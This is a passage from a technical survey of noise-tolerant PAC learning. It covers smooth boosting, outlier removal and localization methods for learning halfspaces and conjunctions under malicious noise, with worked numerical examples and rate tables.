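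The same theorem covers other ways of measuring length, and measuring it by the largest coordinate suits conjunctions. The weak learner then in effect picks the single attribute that correlates most strongly with the labels, such as "nervous". A conjunction of k literals is a halfspace because, if each true literal counts as +1 and each false one as −1, their sum minus k − 1 is 1 when all the literals are true and at most −1 otherwise. The absolute values of the coefficients, including the constant term, add up to 2k − 1, so 1/(2k − 1) replaces γ and the tolerated noise rate is ε/(32(2k − 1)).

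For k = 3 and ε = 0.2, this rate is 0.125 percent regardless of the number of attributes. With the constants used earlier, Valiant's counting rule tolerates less noise than that once there are more than 40 attributes. The rate is of order ε/k, so it also avoids the log(1/ε) factor in the rate that Aslam and Decatur obtained with statistical queries. However, the sample size grows as (k/ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

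### Fewer rounds with the same cap

SmoothBoost's number of rounds grows like 1/ε, whereas AdaBoost's grows only like log(1/ε). Barak, Hardt and Kale (2009) closed this gap in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, building on an algorithm Kale had published two years earlier. They were studying the hard-core lemma, the complexity theory result that if every small circuit gets a function wrong on a modest share of inputs, there is a sizeable set of inputs on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. The proof corresponds to smooth boosting, with circuits as the weak hypotheses.

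In this version, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each correctly classified record by 1 − τ. It then restores smoothness by scaling up all the weights until their average is κ, capping any that would exceed 1. Suppose κ is 0.5 and four records have weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Scaling by 2.5 gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 2, and capping the last weight at 1 leaves an average of exactly 0.5. This operation is a Bregman projection, which finds the closest set of weights, measured by relative entropy, that has the required average.

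The number of rounds falls to order log(1/κ)/τ². For κ = 0.025 and τ = 0.1, that is about 370 rounds instead of 4,000, ignoring constants. As in SmoothBoost, no record can hold more than 1/(κm) of the weight, so corrupted records still hold at most η/κ of it and the tolerated noise rate stays the same.

### Privacy and the limits of its noise guarantee

A cap on each record's influence also helps protect privacy. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in the sample barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020), in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*, designed a smooth boosting algorithm with this property. In each round, it recomputes the weights from the list of earlier hypotheses and applies a single projection, so for a fixed list, changing one record shifts the distribution only by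 an amount of order 1/(κm).

For halfspaces with a margin, they use Servedio's weak learner and add Gaussian noise to the average z to limit what it reveals about any one record. The algorithm is private and efficient, but their theorem covers only random classification noise, at a rate of order εγ. Servedio's theorem covers malicious noise at a rate of the same order.

Bun and colleagues also explain why one of their proof methods doesn't extend to a malicious adversary. Differential privacy can guarantee that a hypothesis performs about as well on new data as on the sample, because the hypothesis can't depend much on any individual record. To use this with noisy data, they treat the noise as part of the algorithm, which works if the noise affects each record separately. But an adversary that sees the whole sample may respond to a change in one clean record by changing many corrupted ones.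 Corruption and learning together are then no longer private, so the guarantee fails.

### The extra examples that smoothness costs

Existing smooth boosting algorithms need on the order of 1/τ² times as many examples as the weak learner. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that this factor is unavoidable in general, up to logarithmic factors. They constructed classes for which a weak learner needs only m examples on any smooth distribution, but reaching 99 percent accuracy on the uniform distribution takes about m/τ² examples, even with unlimited computing time.

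If the weak learner works on every distribution, not just on smooth ones, a factor of order 1/τ is enough. For τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this means 10 times as many examples instead of 100. However, the known method that achieves the smaller factor is not efficient, and efficient boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost also need a factor of order 1/τ².

These results concern clean data, so they don't lower the noise rate that smooth boosting can tolerate. But they limit how much data smooth boosting can save when the weak learner works only on smooth distributions. The loss in sample efficiency is largest for weak learners with a small advantage, such as the averaging method for halfspaces, whose guaranteed advantage is only γ/4.

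### Less frequent projections

*QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the algorithm that uses Bregman projections to a quantum computer. Its running time is of order W/(√ε · τ⁴), up to logarithmic factors, where W is the weak learner's running time. This dependence on ε is better than that of any earlier boosting algorithm, but the analysis assumes a quantum memory with fast read access, which is hard to build. The number of rounds is still of order log(1/ε)/τ².

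One of their changes, projecting only once every 1/τ rounds, weakens smoothness. Between projections, the total weight can shrink by a factor of up to 1 − τ per round, so it may fall to a little over 1/e, or 37 percent, of its required minimum. This raises the cap on a record's share by a factor of up to about 2.7. Abbas and colleagues prove their accuracy guarantee for clean data, but the bound on corrupted weight still holds if multiplied by this factor. In the example with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.002, corrupted records could hold up to about 5.4 percent of the weight instead of 2 percent. With the same weak learner, the tolerated noise rate would fall by the same constant factor and remain proportional to ε.

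## Halfspaces: averaging and outlier removal

Halfspaces are easy to learn from clean data. As Servedio explains, each labelled example gives a linear inequality in the hyperplane's unknown coefficients, so linear programming finds a consistent halfspace in polynomial time. But there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces under every distribution when an adversary corrupts even a small fixed share of the data. Most work on halfspaces under malicious noise therefore assumes a well-behaved distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere.

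### Why the distribution has to be well behaved

Empirical risk minimization is NP-hard for halfspaces. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) traces this result to Richard Karp's paper on NP-hard problems. Finding a halfspace that does even slightly better than guessing is also hard, because every conjunction is a halfspace, so the hardness result of Feldman and colleagues for conjunctions applies.

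Daniely gives evidence that a learner would also fail with other kinds of hypothesis, based on a problem called random K-XOR. The input is a long list of constraints on yes-or-no variables. Each constraint requires the XOR of K variables, some of them negated, to be true. If the list is random, any assignment satisfies about half of the constraints. If some assignment satisfies all of them, Gaussian elimination finds it. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random list from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a fixed fraction of the constraints.

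Under this assumption, for every efficient learner there is a distribution on which it does not do noticeably better than guessing, even though some halfspace disagrees with only 0.1 percent of the labels. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and remains unproven, although several large families of algorithms provably fail on the problem. Daniely proves a similar result for statistical-query learners without any assumption, but with a disagreement rate that shrinks slowly as d grows.

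As with conjunctions, a malicious adversary can produce such data, so Daniely's assumption also rules out an efficient distribution-free learner that tolerates a fixed malicious noise rate in every dimension. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues still cite the presumed hardness of learning halfspaces with label noise as a reason to restrict the distribution.

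Efficient distribution-free methods tolerate a noise rate of order ε/d. One is Kearns and Li's method of rerunning a learner until its sample is clean. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) describes another, due to Ravi Kannan. If no halfspace fits the sample, Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, implies that some group of d + 1 examples cannot be fit by any halfspace. At least one of them must be corrupted, so the learner deletes the whole group and repeats. Each deletion may remove d clean examples along with a single corrupted one, so the noise rate has to be about d times lower than ε. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the method tolerates one corrupted example in 100,000, ignoring constants.

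### Averaging points on a sphere

Suppose the clean points are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and the target is again the sign of u · x for an unknown unit vector u. The averaging algorithm multiplies each point by its label and computes the average v, as SmoothBoost's weak learner does, but with equal weights. It then predicts with the sign of v · x.

On the sphere, this average is accurate without boosting. The clean points' components perpendicular to u point in every direction equally often, so they cancel out in a large sample. This leaves a component along u equal to the mean of |u · x|, about 0.8/√d, so the average v points along u. If corruption turns v by an angle θ, the hypothesis mislabels a fraction θ/π of the sphere.

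This method is vulnerable because the clean average is so short. In 10,000 dimensions its length is about 0.008, because a typical clean point is almost perpendicular to u. A corrupted point has length 1 and can lie in any direction the adversary chooses. If 1 percent of the examples are corrupted and all lie at the same point perpendicular to u, they add a vector of length 0.01 to the average. This turns v by about 52 degrees and gives an error of 29 percent. The adversary can do more damage by placing them at −u with the label +1. They then outweigh the clean points, so v points in the opposite direction to u and the hypothesis misclassifies nearly every point.

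Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, showed that averaging tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/√d. They average only the positive examples, which changes the rate by at most a constant factor. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging can reach 10 percent error with a noise rate of about 0.25 percent if the sample is very large.

An adversary that can change only labels does far less damage to averaging. The examples are still points from the sphere, and hardly any of them extend more than a few times 1/√d in a given direction. In 10,000 dimensions, flipping 1 percent of the labels can push the average sideways by only about 0.0005, which gives an error of about 2 percent. Both this push and the clean average shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the damage doesn't grow with the dimension. Kalai and colleagues prove that averaging has an error of order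 η√log(1/η) when the adversary flips a fraction η of the labels.

### Deleting points that are too close together

The attack works because the corrupted points are all in the same place, whereas clean points are spread out. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, their inner product is typically about 0.01 in size, so the distance between them is within about half a percent of √2.

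Kalai and colleagues use this in a simple preprocessing step. If two points with the same label are noticeably closer than √2, the algorithm deletes both, repeating until no such pair remains, and then averages the rest. Two clean points are very unlikely to be that close, so each deleted pair contains at least one corrupted point. Unlike usual outlier removal, the algorithm looks for points that are too near to others rather than too far away.

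The corrupted points that survive have to be spread out, and this limits how far they can pull the average. Kalai and colleagues prove it with results on sphere packing, but a short calculation gives the same order. The squared length of an average of M vectors is the average of all their inner products, including that of each vector with itself. If no two different points have an inner product above b, the squared length is at most

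b + 1/M.

The deletion rule allows b of order √(log(d/ε)/d). In 10,000 dimensions, b might be 0.1. The average of many surviving corrupted points then has length at most about 0.32 instead of 1, so at a noise rate of 1 percent they contribute at most 0.0032 to the overall average. This is less than half the length of the clean average, and the error is at most about 13 percent.

In general, the corrupted average can have length (log(d/ε)/d)^(1/4), while the clean average has length of order 1/√d. Comparing the two gives a tolerated noise rate of order

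ε/(d · log(d/ε))^(1/4).

According to Kalai and colleagues, this was the highest malicious noise rate that any polynomial-time algorithm was known to tolerate for a nontrivial halfspace problem. This rate still tends to zero as the dimension grows, because points that are nearly perpendicular to one another can all have a small positive component in the same direction.

### Finding the direction of the attack

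In their 2009 paper, Klivans and colleagues look for this shared lean directly. Points that pull the average in a direction w must have large projections w · x, so they also increase the average of (w · x)², which is the variance in that direction. For clean points, the variance is 1/d in every direction, or 0.0001 in 10,000 dimensions. If 1 percent of the examples are at w, they add 0.01 to the variance, making it about 100 times too large, even though they add only slightly more to the average than the clean points do.

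Every point on the sphere has a large projection in its own direction, so one large projection is not evidence that a point is noise. The algorithm therefore deletes points only along a direction where the total variance is suspiciously high. Given m examples, it works as follows.

1. Find the unit vector w for which the average of (w · x)² is largest.
2. If this average is below 10 · ln(m)/d, go to step 4.
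3. Otherwise, delete every example for which (w · x)² is at least 10 · ln(m)/d, and return to step 1.
4. Multiply each remaining point by its label, and use the average as the normal vector of the hypothesis.

Step 1 is principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. It is fast because w is the leading eigenvector of a d-by-d matrix.

The cutoff is so high that few clean points are lost. For any fixed direction, a clean point exceeds the cutoff with probability about 1/m⁵. But the algorithm chooses the direction w after seeing the data, so the proof uses VC theory to cover all directions at once. The resulting bound is that each pass deletes at most 6d · ln(m) clean points.

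Each pass that deletes anything also deletes many corrupted points. In such a pass, the sum of (w · x)² over the sample is at least 10m · ln(m)/d. Clean points contribute at most 2m/d, so corrupted points contribute more than 9m · ln(m)/d. At most half of the sample is corrupted, so the corrupted points below the cutoff contribute at most 5m · ln(m)/d, and those above it contribute at least 4m · ln(m)/d. Each point contributes at most 1, so at least 4m · ln(m)/d corrupted points are above the cutoff, and the algorithm deletes them all.

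The adversary runs out of points after at most d/(8 · ln m) passes, and by then the algorithm has deleted fewer than d² clean points. This is a negligible share of the sample, since the proof uses at least order d³ points. In 10,000 dimensions with 10¹² examples, the algorithm makes at most 45 passes and removes less than 0.01 percent of the clean points.

When the algorithm stops, some corrupted points may remain, but they can no longer pull hard in one direction. Suppose they make up a fraction η of the sample and their average projection onto some direction is a. They then contribute at least ηa² to the variance there, so ηa² is below 10 · ln(m)/d. The shift they cause in the average is ηa, which is therefore at most

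√(10η · ln(m)/d).

The clean average has length 0.8/√d, so the factor √d cancels in the comparison. The error is of order √(η · log m), and because m is polynomial in d and 1/ε, the algorithm tolerates a noise rate of order

ε²/log(d/ε).

The dimension now appears only inside a logarithm. However, the constants in the proof are loose enough to let some attacks go undetected. In 10,000 dimensions with 10¹² examples, the threshold in step 2 is 0.028, so the algorithm would miss the attack that puts 1 percent of the points in one place. In a million dimensions with 10¹⁸ examples, the threshold is 0.0004, and the algorithm would detect the same attack easily.

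### Log-concave distributions

Few real datasets resemble a uniform sample from a sphere. Klivans and colleagues also cover isotropic log-concave distributions, which have mean zero, identity covariance, and a density whose logarithm is concave. Examples include the standard Gaussian and, after a suitable linear transformation, the uniform distribution on any convex body.

For these distributions, averaging can fail even without noise. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a square centred at the origin, and u points in the direction (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the horizontal. Because of the square's shape, the average of the clean points, each multiplied by its label, is only 20 degrees from the horizontal. The resulting halfspace mislabels about 3.4 percent of the square, and more data doesn't reduce this error.

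The average is still better than guessing, so Klivans and colleagues use it, after outlier removal, as the weak learner in a smooth boosting algorithm. Boosting reweights the sample, which means that the weak learner no longer faces a log-concave distribution. But smoothness ensures that no event becomes more than 1/ε times as likely as before, and two properties of log-concave distributions survive this well enough:

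- Large projections are rare. Under the original distribution, a projection exceeds β in size with probability at most e^(1−β), so after reweighting the probability is still at most e^(1−β)/ε. A cutoff of order log(d/ε) therefore removes few clean points.
- Points do not crowd around the boundary. Under the original distribution, at most a fraction ε/2 of the points lie within ε/4 of it. After reweighting, this is at most half, so the clean average still extends at least ε/8 along u.

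Reweighting can also raise the share of corrupted points from η to η/ε. By the same variance argument, these can shift the average by an amount of order √(η/ε) · log(d/ε). This has to be smaller than the clean average, whose guaranteed length is of order ε, so the tolerated noise rate is of order

ε³/log²(d/ε).

As far as Klivans and colleagues knew, this was the first efficient algorithm for malicious noise under general isotropic log-concave distributions. It is far from practical because SmoothBoost's number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the weak learner's advantage, and the guaranteed advantage is only of order ε²/(d · log(d/ε)), or about one in ten million for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions. If the adversary can change only labels, outlier removal is unnecessary and the tolerated rate rises to order ε³/log(1/ε).

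### The rates in numbers

The table shows the tolerated noise rates for ε = 0.1 with every unspecified constant set to 1, so it indicates how the guarantees scale rather than what each algorithm would achieve on real data.

| Method | Clean distribution | 10,000 dimensions | 1 billion dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning or Kannan's method | Any | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| Averaging | Uniform on the sphere | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
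| Deleting close pairs, then averaging | Uniform on the sphere | 0.54% | 0.026% |
| Variance-based outlier removal, then averaging | Uniform on the sphere | 0.087% | 0.043% |
| Variance-based outlier removal with boosting | Isotropic log-concave | 0.00075% | 0.00019% |

By these formulas, variance-based outlier removal tolerates more noise than deleting close pairs only above about 90 million dimensions. The noise rate it tolerates barely falls as d grows, but that rate has an additional factor of ε, which outweighs this advantage at moderate dimensions.

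All these rates are far below the Kearns–Li limit of ε/(1 + ε), which is 9.1 percent for ε = 0.1. In 10,000 dimensions, the 2009 rate for the sphere is about 100 times lower than this limit, and the rate for log-concave distributions is about 12,000 times lower. On the sphere, where no single point has much probability, the two-rule argument rules out only rates above 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 16.7 percent for the same ε.

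The gap widens as the required accuracy increases. Halving ε halves the Kearns–Li limit but reduces the noise rate that outlier removal tolerates on the sphere to less than a quarter. The square in ε²/log(d/ε) comes from the variance test. Ignoring the logarithm, the test still allows a fraction η of corrupted points to shift the average by about √η times the length it would have without noise. At a noise rate of 0.01 percent, the shift is about 1 percent of that length.

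## Halfspaces: localization and near-optimal noise rates

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, improve on the noise rate of ε²/log(d/ε) with an algorithm that repeatedly halves the error until it reaches ε. Each round uses only the points close to the current hyperplane, a technique known as localization. This was the first efficient algorithm to tolerate a malicious noise rate of Ω(ε) for halfspaces through the origin under isotropic log-concave distributions. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension d, and it is within a constant factor of what any learner can tolerate, even when the clean points are uniform on a sphere.

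### One round

Let u be the unit normal vector of the target's hyperplane and w that of the current hypothesis. Under an isotropic log-concave distribution, the error of w is within constant factors of the angle between u and w. For a standard Gaussian, it is exactly the angle divided by π. Each round starts with an upper bound on this angle and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw new examples and keep only those in the band |w · x| ≤ b, where b is a constant multiple of the angle bound.
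2. Give each point in the band a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for points that make the data suspiciously spread out.
3. Among the vectors within a distance r of w, find one that approximately minimizes the weighted hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of mistakes.
4. Rescale this vector to length 1, make it the new w, and halve b and r.

The radius r is of the same order as b and large enough for u to lie within r of w. The initial w must be less than 90 degrees from u. For a random vector w, either w or −w satisfies this, so the learner can try both and test the results.

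### Why constant error inside the band is enough

Two hyperplanes at a small angle disagree mainly about points close to both of them. If the data are Gaussian, w is at a small angle α (in radians) from u, and b = 2α, then only about 2 percent of w's mistakes lie outside the band. By the same calculation, the probability that a new hypothesis within an angle α of w disagrees with w outside the band is at most about 2 percent of w's error. The new hypothesis's mistakes outside the band therefore add up to at most about 4 percent of w's error.

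The band contains a fraction of about 1.6α of the clean points, five times the old error of α/π. If the new hypothesis mislabels 9 percent of the points in the band, these mistakes contribute about 45 percent of the old error. The total error is just under half the old error.

The figure of 9 percent doesn't depend on α, so the learner never has to be very accurate on the points in the band. Its overall accuracy improves because the band contains a smaller and smaller part of the distribution. For other isotropic log-concave distributions the constants differ, but a result by Balcan and Long ensures that the share of mistakes outside the band can be made as small as desired by widening the band, with its width still proportional to α.

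### How the noise rate grows

The adversary knows w, so it can place all its points in the band. A clean Gaussian point falls in a narrow band with probability about 0.8b, and the probability is of order b for any isotropic log-concave distribution. Corrupted points can therefore make up a fraction of order η/b of the points in the band.

This fraction rises as the band narrows, and the rounds can continue as long as it stays below some constant. Since the error is proportional to b, the last band has width of order ε, and the algorithm can tolerate a noise rate of a constant times ε.

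The table shows the rounds for Gaussian data with ε = 0.01 and a noise rate of 0.1 percent, assuming every round succeeds. The first round uses all the points.

| Round | Error before the round | Band half-width b | Clean points inside the band | Corrupted share of the band | Error allowed inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 100% | 0.10% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.57 | 88% | 0.11% | 13% |
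| 3 | 12.5% | 0.79 | 57% | 0.18% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.39 | 31% | 0.33% | 9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.20 | 16% | 0.64% | 9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.10 | 8% | 1.3% | 9% |

After round 6, the error is at most 0.8 percent and the learner stops. The corrupted share of the band has grown thirteenfold, while the error allowed inside it has hardly changed since round 3. Six more rounds would raise the corrupted share to about 45 percent, so the learner can't keep halving its error indefinitely.

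### Hinge loss

Since ERM is NP-hard for halfspaces, the learner minimizes the average hinge loss inside the band instead. For a point x with label y = ±1 and a scale λ, the hinge loss of a vector v is

max(0, 1 − y(v · x)/λ).

If v has length 1, a point on the correct side of the hyperplane at a distance of at least λ has a loss of 0. A point on the hyperplane has a loss of 1, and a point on the wrong side at a distance of 2λ has a loss of 3. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is at least the error rate. The average loss is also convex in v, which makes it easy to minimize.

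The scale λ shrinks along with the band. If λ is b/20, only about 5 percent of the clean points in the band lie within λ of the target's hyperplane, and the target has no loss on the others, so a vector with low loss exists. If λ stayed fixed while the band narrowed, nearly every point would eventually have a loss of about 1 under any vector close to w, and good and bad vectors would have nearly the same loss.

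However, the loss on a misclassified point grows without limit as the point moves away from the hyperplane. An adversary can exploit this by putting a mislabelled point close to the target's hyperplane but extremely far from the origin. Turning the hyperplane slightly then changes the loss on this point by an amount that can outweigh the losses on all the clean points.

Discarding very long points helps only partly. Clean points typically have length √d, so the learner must keep corrupted points of that length too, and one of them can add about √d times as much hinge loss as a typical clean point. According to Awasthi and colleagues, minimizing hinge loss with bands but no further protection tolerates a noise rate of about ε/√d, compared with ε²/√d without bands. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.01, these rates are 0.01 percent and 0.0001 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

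### Soft outlier removal

To remove the factor of √d, Awasthi and colleagues test the variance in the band, meaning the average of (v · x)², for vectors v close to w. Clean points in the band have a variance of about 1 in most directions, but along w they all lie between −b and b. In any direction within r of w, the clean variance is only of order b² + r². For Gaussian data in round 6, this variance is at most about 0.006, so the algorithm can use a far stricter test than that of Klivans and colleagues, whose outlier removal uses the whole distribution.

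The algorithm looks for a weight q(x) between 0 and 1 for each point in the band, subject to two conditions:

- The weights add up to nearly the number of points in the band, falling short by at most a small constant fraction.
- For every v within r of w and of length at most 1, the average of q(x)(v · x)² is at most a constant times b² + r².

Suitable weights exist, because giving clean points weight 1 and corrupted points weight 0 satisfies both conditions. The algorithm can find suitable weights without knowing which points are corrupted by solving a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each v. To check a set of weights, it uses a variant of principal component analysis to find the v with the largest weighted variance, which takes polynomial time. The removal is "soft" because a suspicious point may keep part of its weight.

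A corrupted point may even keep all its weight if it doesn't increase the variance much, but then it can't do much harm. Suppose corrupted points hold a share ρ of the weight and the weighted variance is at most V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they contribute at most

ρ + √(ρV)/λ

to the average hinge loss. Since √V and λ are both proportional to b, this is of order √ρ, or √(η/b).

The same square root limited outlier removal on the sphere, where the error itself had to be below ε. Here the loss only has to stay below a constant, so η/b only has to stay below another constant. The square root therefore no longer affects how the noise rate depends on ε.

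It does make the constant very small. For Gaussian data and the bands in the table, these inequalities guarantee success only at noise rates below ε/10,000. The table's rate of 0.1 percent shows how noise accumulates in the band but is well outside that guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues leave the constant unspecified. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) proves that, in a related setting where the clean data has a margin, the square root is unavoidable for methods that set weights without using labels and test only variances. Testing higher moments reduces the loss but takes longer.

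An adversary that can change only labels can't add extreme points, so the algorithm can skip the reweighting and still tolerate a noise rate of Ω(ε).

### Paying only for useful labels

In active learning, the learner sees points without labels and then chooses which labels to request. Balcan, Andrei Broder and Tong Zhang introduced the shrinking bands in 2007 to save labels, without regard to computing time. Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm also saves labels under malicious noise, provided the adversary has to fix each label when it supplies the point. The learner can choose the band and the weights without any labels, then request labels only for the points it will use.

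Suppose each round needs n labelled points in its band. For ε = 0.01, the learner draws about 26n points in six rounds but requests only 6n labels. For ε = 0.0001, it draws about 3,300n points in 13 rounds and requests 13n labels. The number of points grows like 1/ε, while the number of labels grows only like log(1/ε), apart from a slow increase in n. A learner that receives labels for randomly drawn points needs labels in proportion to 1/ε, even without noise.

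### Reducing the sample size

The original analysis required on the order of d³ points in each band, up to logarithmic factors. Shen and Zhang (2020) reduced this to d² in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, and Shen (2021) reduced it to d while leaving the algorithm almost unchanged.

The sample has to be large enough for the clean points to pass the variance test in every direction near w. The original proof used a general bound in which the required sample size depends on how large (v · x)² can get for a single point. This can be about d times its average, which multiplies the usual d by d².

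Shen instead writes v as w + rz, where z has length at most 1. Then

(v · x)² ≤ 2(w · x)² + 2r²(z · x)².

The first term is at most 2b² for every point in the band. The largest average of (z · x)² over all z is the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ, a d-by-d matrix. A Chernoff bound for random matrices shows that this eigenvalue stays below a constant once the band contains on the order of d clean points, up to logarithmic factors.

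Only a fraction of order ε of points fall in the last band, so the total sample size is of order d/ε. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, since learning halfspaces takes about this many examples even without noise. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000 examples instead of the original 100 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Nasty noise, one batch at a time

Shen extended the same noise rate and sample size to nasty noise. A nasty adversary can delete clean points, so the matrix bound doesn't apply directly to the clean points that remain in the band. Shen instead applies the bound to the surviving and deleted clean points together, which form a random sample from the band, although the learner never sees the deleted ones. If η is a small enough multiple of ε, the deleted points are only a small constant fraction of this full clean set, and the weighted loss on the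 received points stays close to the loss on the full clean set.

This result relaxes the noise model. The learner requests a new batch of examples in each round, on the order of log(1/ε) batches, and the adversary sees only one batch at a time. In the original model, all the examples come in a single batch, so the adversary would see the data for all rounds before the first one begins.

Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart had published an efficient algorithm that needs only one batch and also learns richer classes. But according to Shen, when it learns halfspaces under general log-concave distributions, it tolerates a noise rate of only ε^c for some constant c > 1. Shen left open whether an efficient learner with a single batch could achieve both a near-optimal nasty noise rate and a near-optimal sample size.

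### When few coordinates matter

Shen and Zhang's algorithm takes advantage of targets that depend on only s of the d coordinates, where s is much smaller than d. It still tolerates a noise rate of Ω(ε), but its sample size is of order s²/ε and it requests only about s labels, up to factors logarithmic in d and 1/ε.

To use fewer examples, the variance test should cover only directions v for which v − w is nearly sparse. One can enforce this by limiting both the length of v − w and the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. But finding the direction of largest variance under both limits is a form of sparse principal component analysis, which is NP-hard.

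Shen and Zhang therefore test a larger set that is easier to search. The variance depends on z = v − w only through the matrix zzᵀ, so they replace this matrix with any positive semidefinite matrix that obeys corresponding limits on its trace and on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method, finds the worst such matrix in polynomial time. The clean points still pass the test if the band contains on the order of s² of them. Without the limit on the trace, the tolerated noise rate would fall to ε/s. At the end of each round, the algorithm sets all but the s largest coordinates of the new vector to zero.

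For d = 10,000, s = 10 and ε = 0.01, s²/ε is 10,000 and d/ε is a million, but Shen and Zhang's bound also contains a factor of log⁵ d, about 66,000 here, so the savings are certain only in much higher dimensions. Even without noise, any active learner needs at least on the order of s(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) labels, so their label count is close to optimal. They don't know whether the sample size has to grow with s² rather than s.

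### Nearly linear running time

Awasthi and colleagues find the weights with the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems that here takes on the order of md⁴ steps for m examples in d dimensions. *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time* (Shen, 2023) reduced this to md steps, up to logarithmic factors, with the same noise rate and sample size. Just reading the data takes md steps. In 1,000 dimensions, md⁴ is a billion times md.

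The faster algorithm uses a simpler variance test, which requires only that the weighted variance in the band stay below a constant in every direction, rather than below b² + r² near w. The inequality for (v · x)² above shows that this is enough. While the ellipsoid method checks one bad direction at a time, Shen's algorithm considers several high-variance directions together and reduces the weights of points that extend far along them. After at most about log d such steps, the largest variance has fallen by at least a quarter or is already low enough. The algorithm then minimizes the hinge loss by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the vector using one randomly chosen example at a time. Whether a similar speed is possible for sparse halfspaces remained open, because the test for them involves sparse principal component analysis.

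For standard Gaussian data, Shen describes an even simpler method that needs no bands. If x is a clean point with label y, the vector √(π/2) · yx has mean u. Learning the halfspace then amounts to estimating a mean from partly corrupted data, for which fast algorithms already existed. This method tolerates a noise rate of order ε/log(1/ε) with about d/ε² examples. On Gaussian data, localization improves the noise rate by only a logarithmic factor, but it reduces the sample size by a factor of 1/ε and covers distributions for which the average of yx doesn't point along u.

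### The role of the distribution

All of the localization algorithms above assume a hyperplane through the origin and clean points from an isotropic log-concave distribution. Awasthi and colleagues credit Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart with extending the results of Awasthi and colleagues to hyperplanes that do not pass through the origin. Awasthi and colleagues also expect their analysis to work for distributions that are nearly log-concave.

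Their proof requires a sizable fraction of the clean points to lie close to the target's hyperplane. Otherwise a narrow band might contain few clean points, and the adversary's points could dominate it. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that problems without such borderline points are usually easier but may need separate treatment. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) shows that an efficient learner can tolerate a constant noise rate, however small ε is, if the clean points keep a margin from the hyperplane and satisfy certain distributional conditions. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) obtains a constant rate for sparse halfspaces too, with a sample size polynomial in s and log d.

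## Halfspaces with a margin

Localization needs many clean points close to the target's hyperplane. In this section, the clean data has a margin γ, so no clean point is closer than γ to the hyperplane. As before, u is the target's unit normal vector and all points have length at most 1. Without further assumptions about the distribution, the Perceptron and SmoothBoost tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εγ.

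A margin alone does not remove the general limit of ε/(1 + ε). Suppose the target in the plane is either the sign of the first coordinate or the sign of the second. Both targets label (0.7, 0.7) positive, but they disagree about (0.7, −0.7). Each point has a margin of 0.7 under either target, so Kearns and Li's two-rule argument still applies. A learner that assumes only a margin might therefore tolerate a noise rate above εγ, but not above ε.

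### Random halfspaces as weak hypotheses

Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, raised the tolerated rate to order

εγ√log(1/γ)

for margins below 1/7. They kept smooth boosting but replaced the weak learner with one that has a larger advantage, which can absorb a larger share of corrupted weight.

The new weak learner picks halfspaces at random without looking at the data. Half of all unit vectors are within 90 degrees of u. A random vector from this half labels any given clean point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π, because the margin keeps the point at an angle of at least γ from the target's hyperplane. A majority vote of k such vectors has an advantage about √k times as large. But k random vectors are all within 90 degrees of u with probability only 2^(−k), so k can't be much larger than log(1/γ) for the search to stay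 efficient.

For γ = 0.01, the learner uses seven vectors. A single vector on the correct side is right at least 50.3 percent of the time, and a vote of seven such vectors at least 50.7 percent. All seven are on the correct side with probability 1/128, so the learner generates many votes, tests them on examples drawn according to the current weights, and keeps the best one. The adversary can interfere only with the test, where its examples change each vote's measured error by at most their share of the weight.

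Long and Servedio acknowledge that the gain is small. The factor √log₂(1/γ) is 2.6 for γ = 0.01 and 4.5 for γ = 0.000001. The final hypothesis is also a vote over many votes rather than a single halfspace. They left open whether a learner that outputs one halfspace can match this rate.

### Why convex losses stop at εγ

Long and Servedio also proved that no algorithm can exceed order εγ by minimizing a convex surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss, if the data has a margin but is otherwise arbitrary. Their proof needs only two clean points in the plane, both positive:

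- a = (0, 1), with probability 1 − 2ε,
- b, which lies on the first axis at a distance of about γ from the origin, with probability 2ε.

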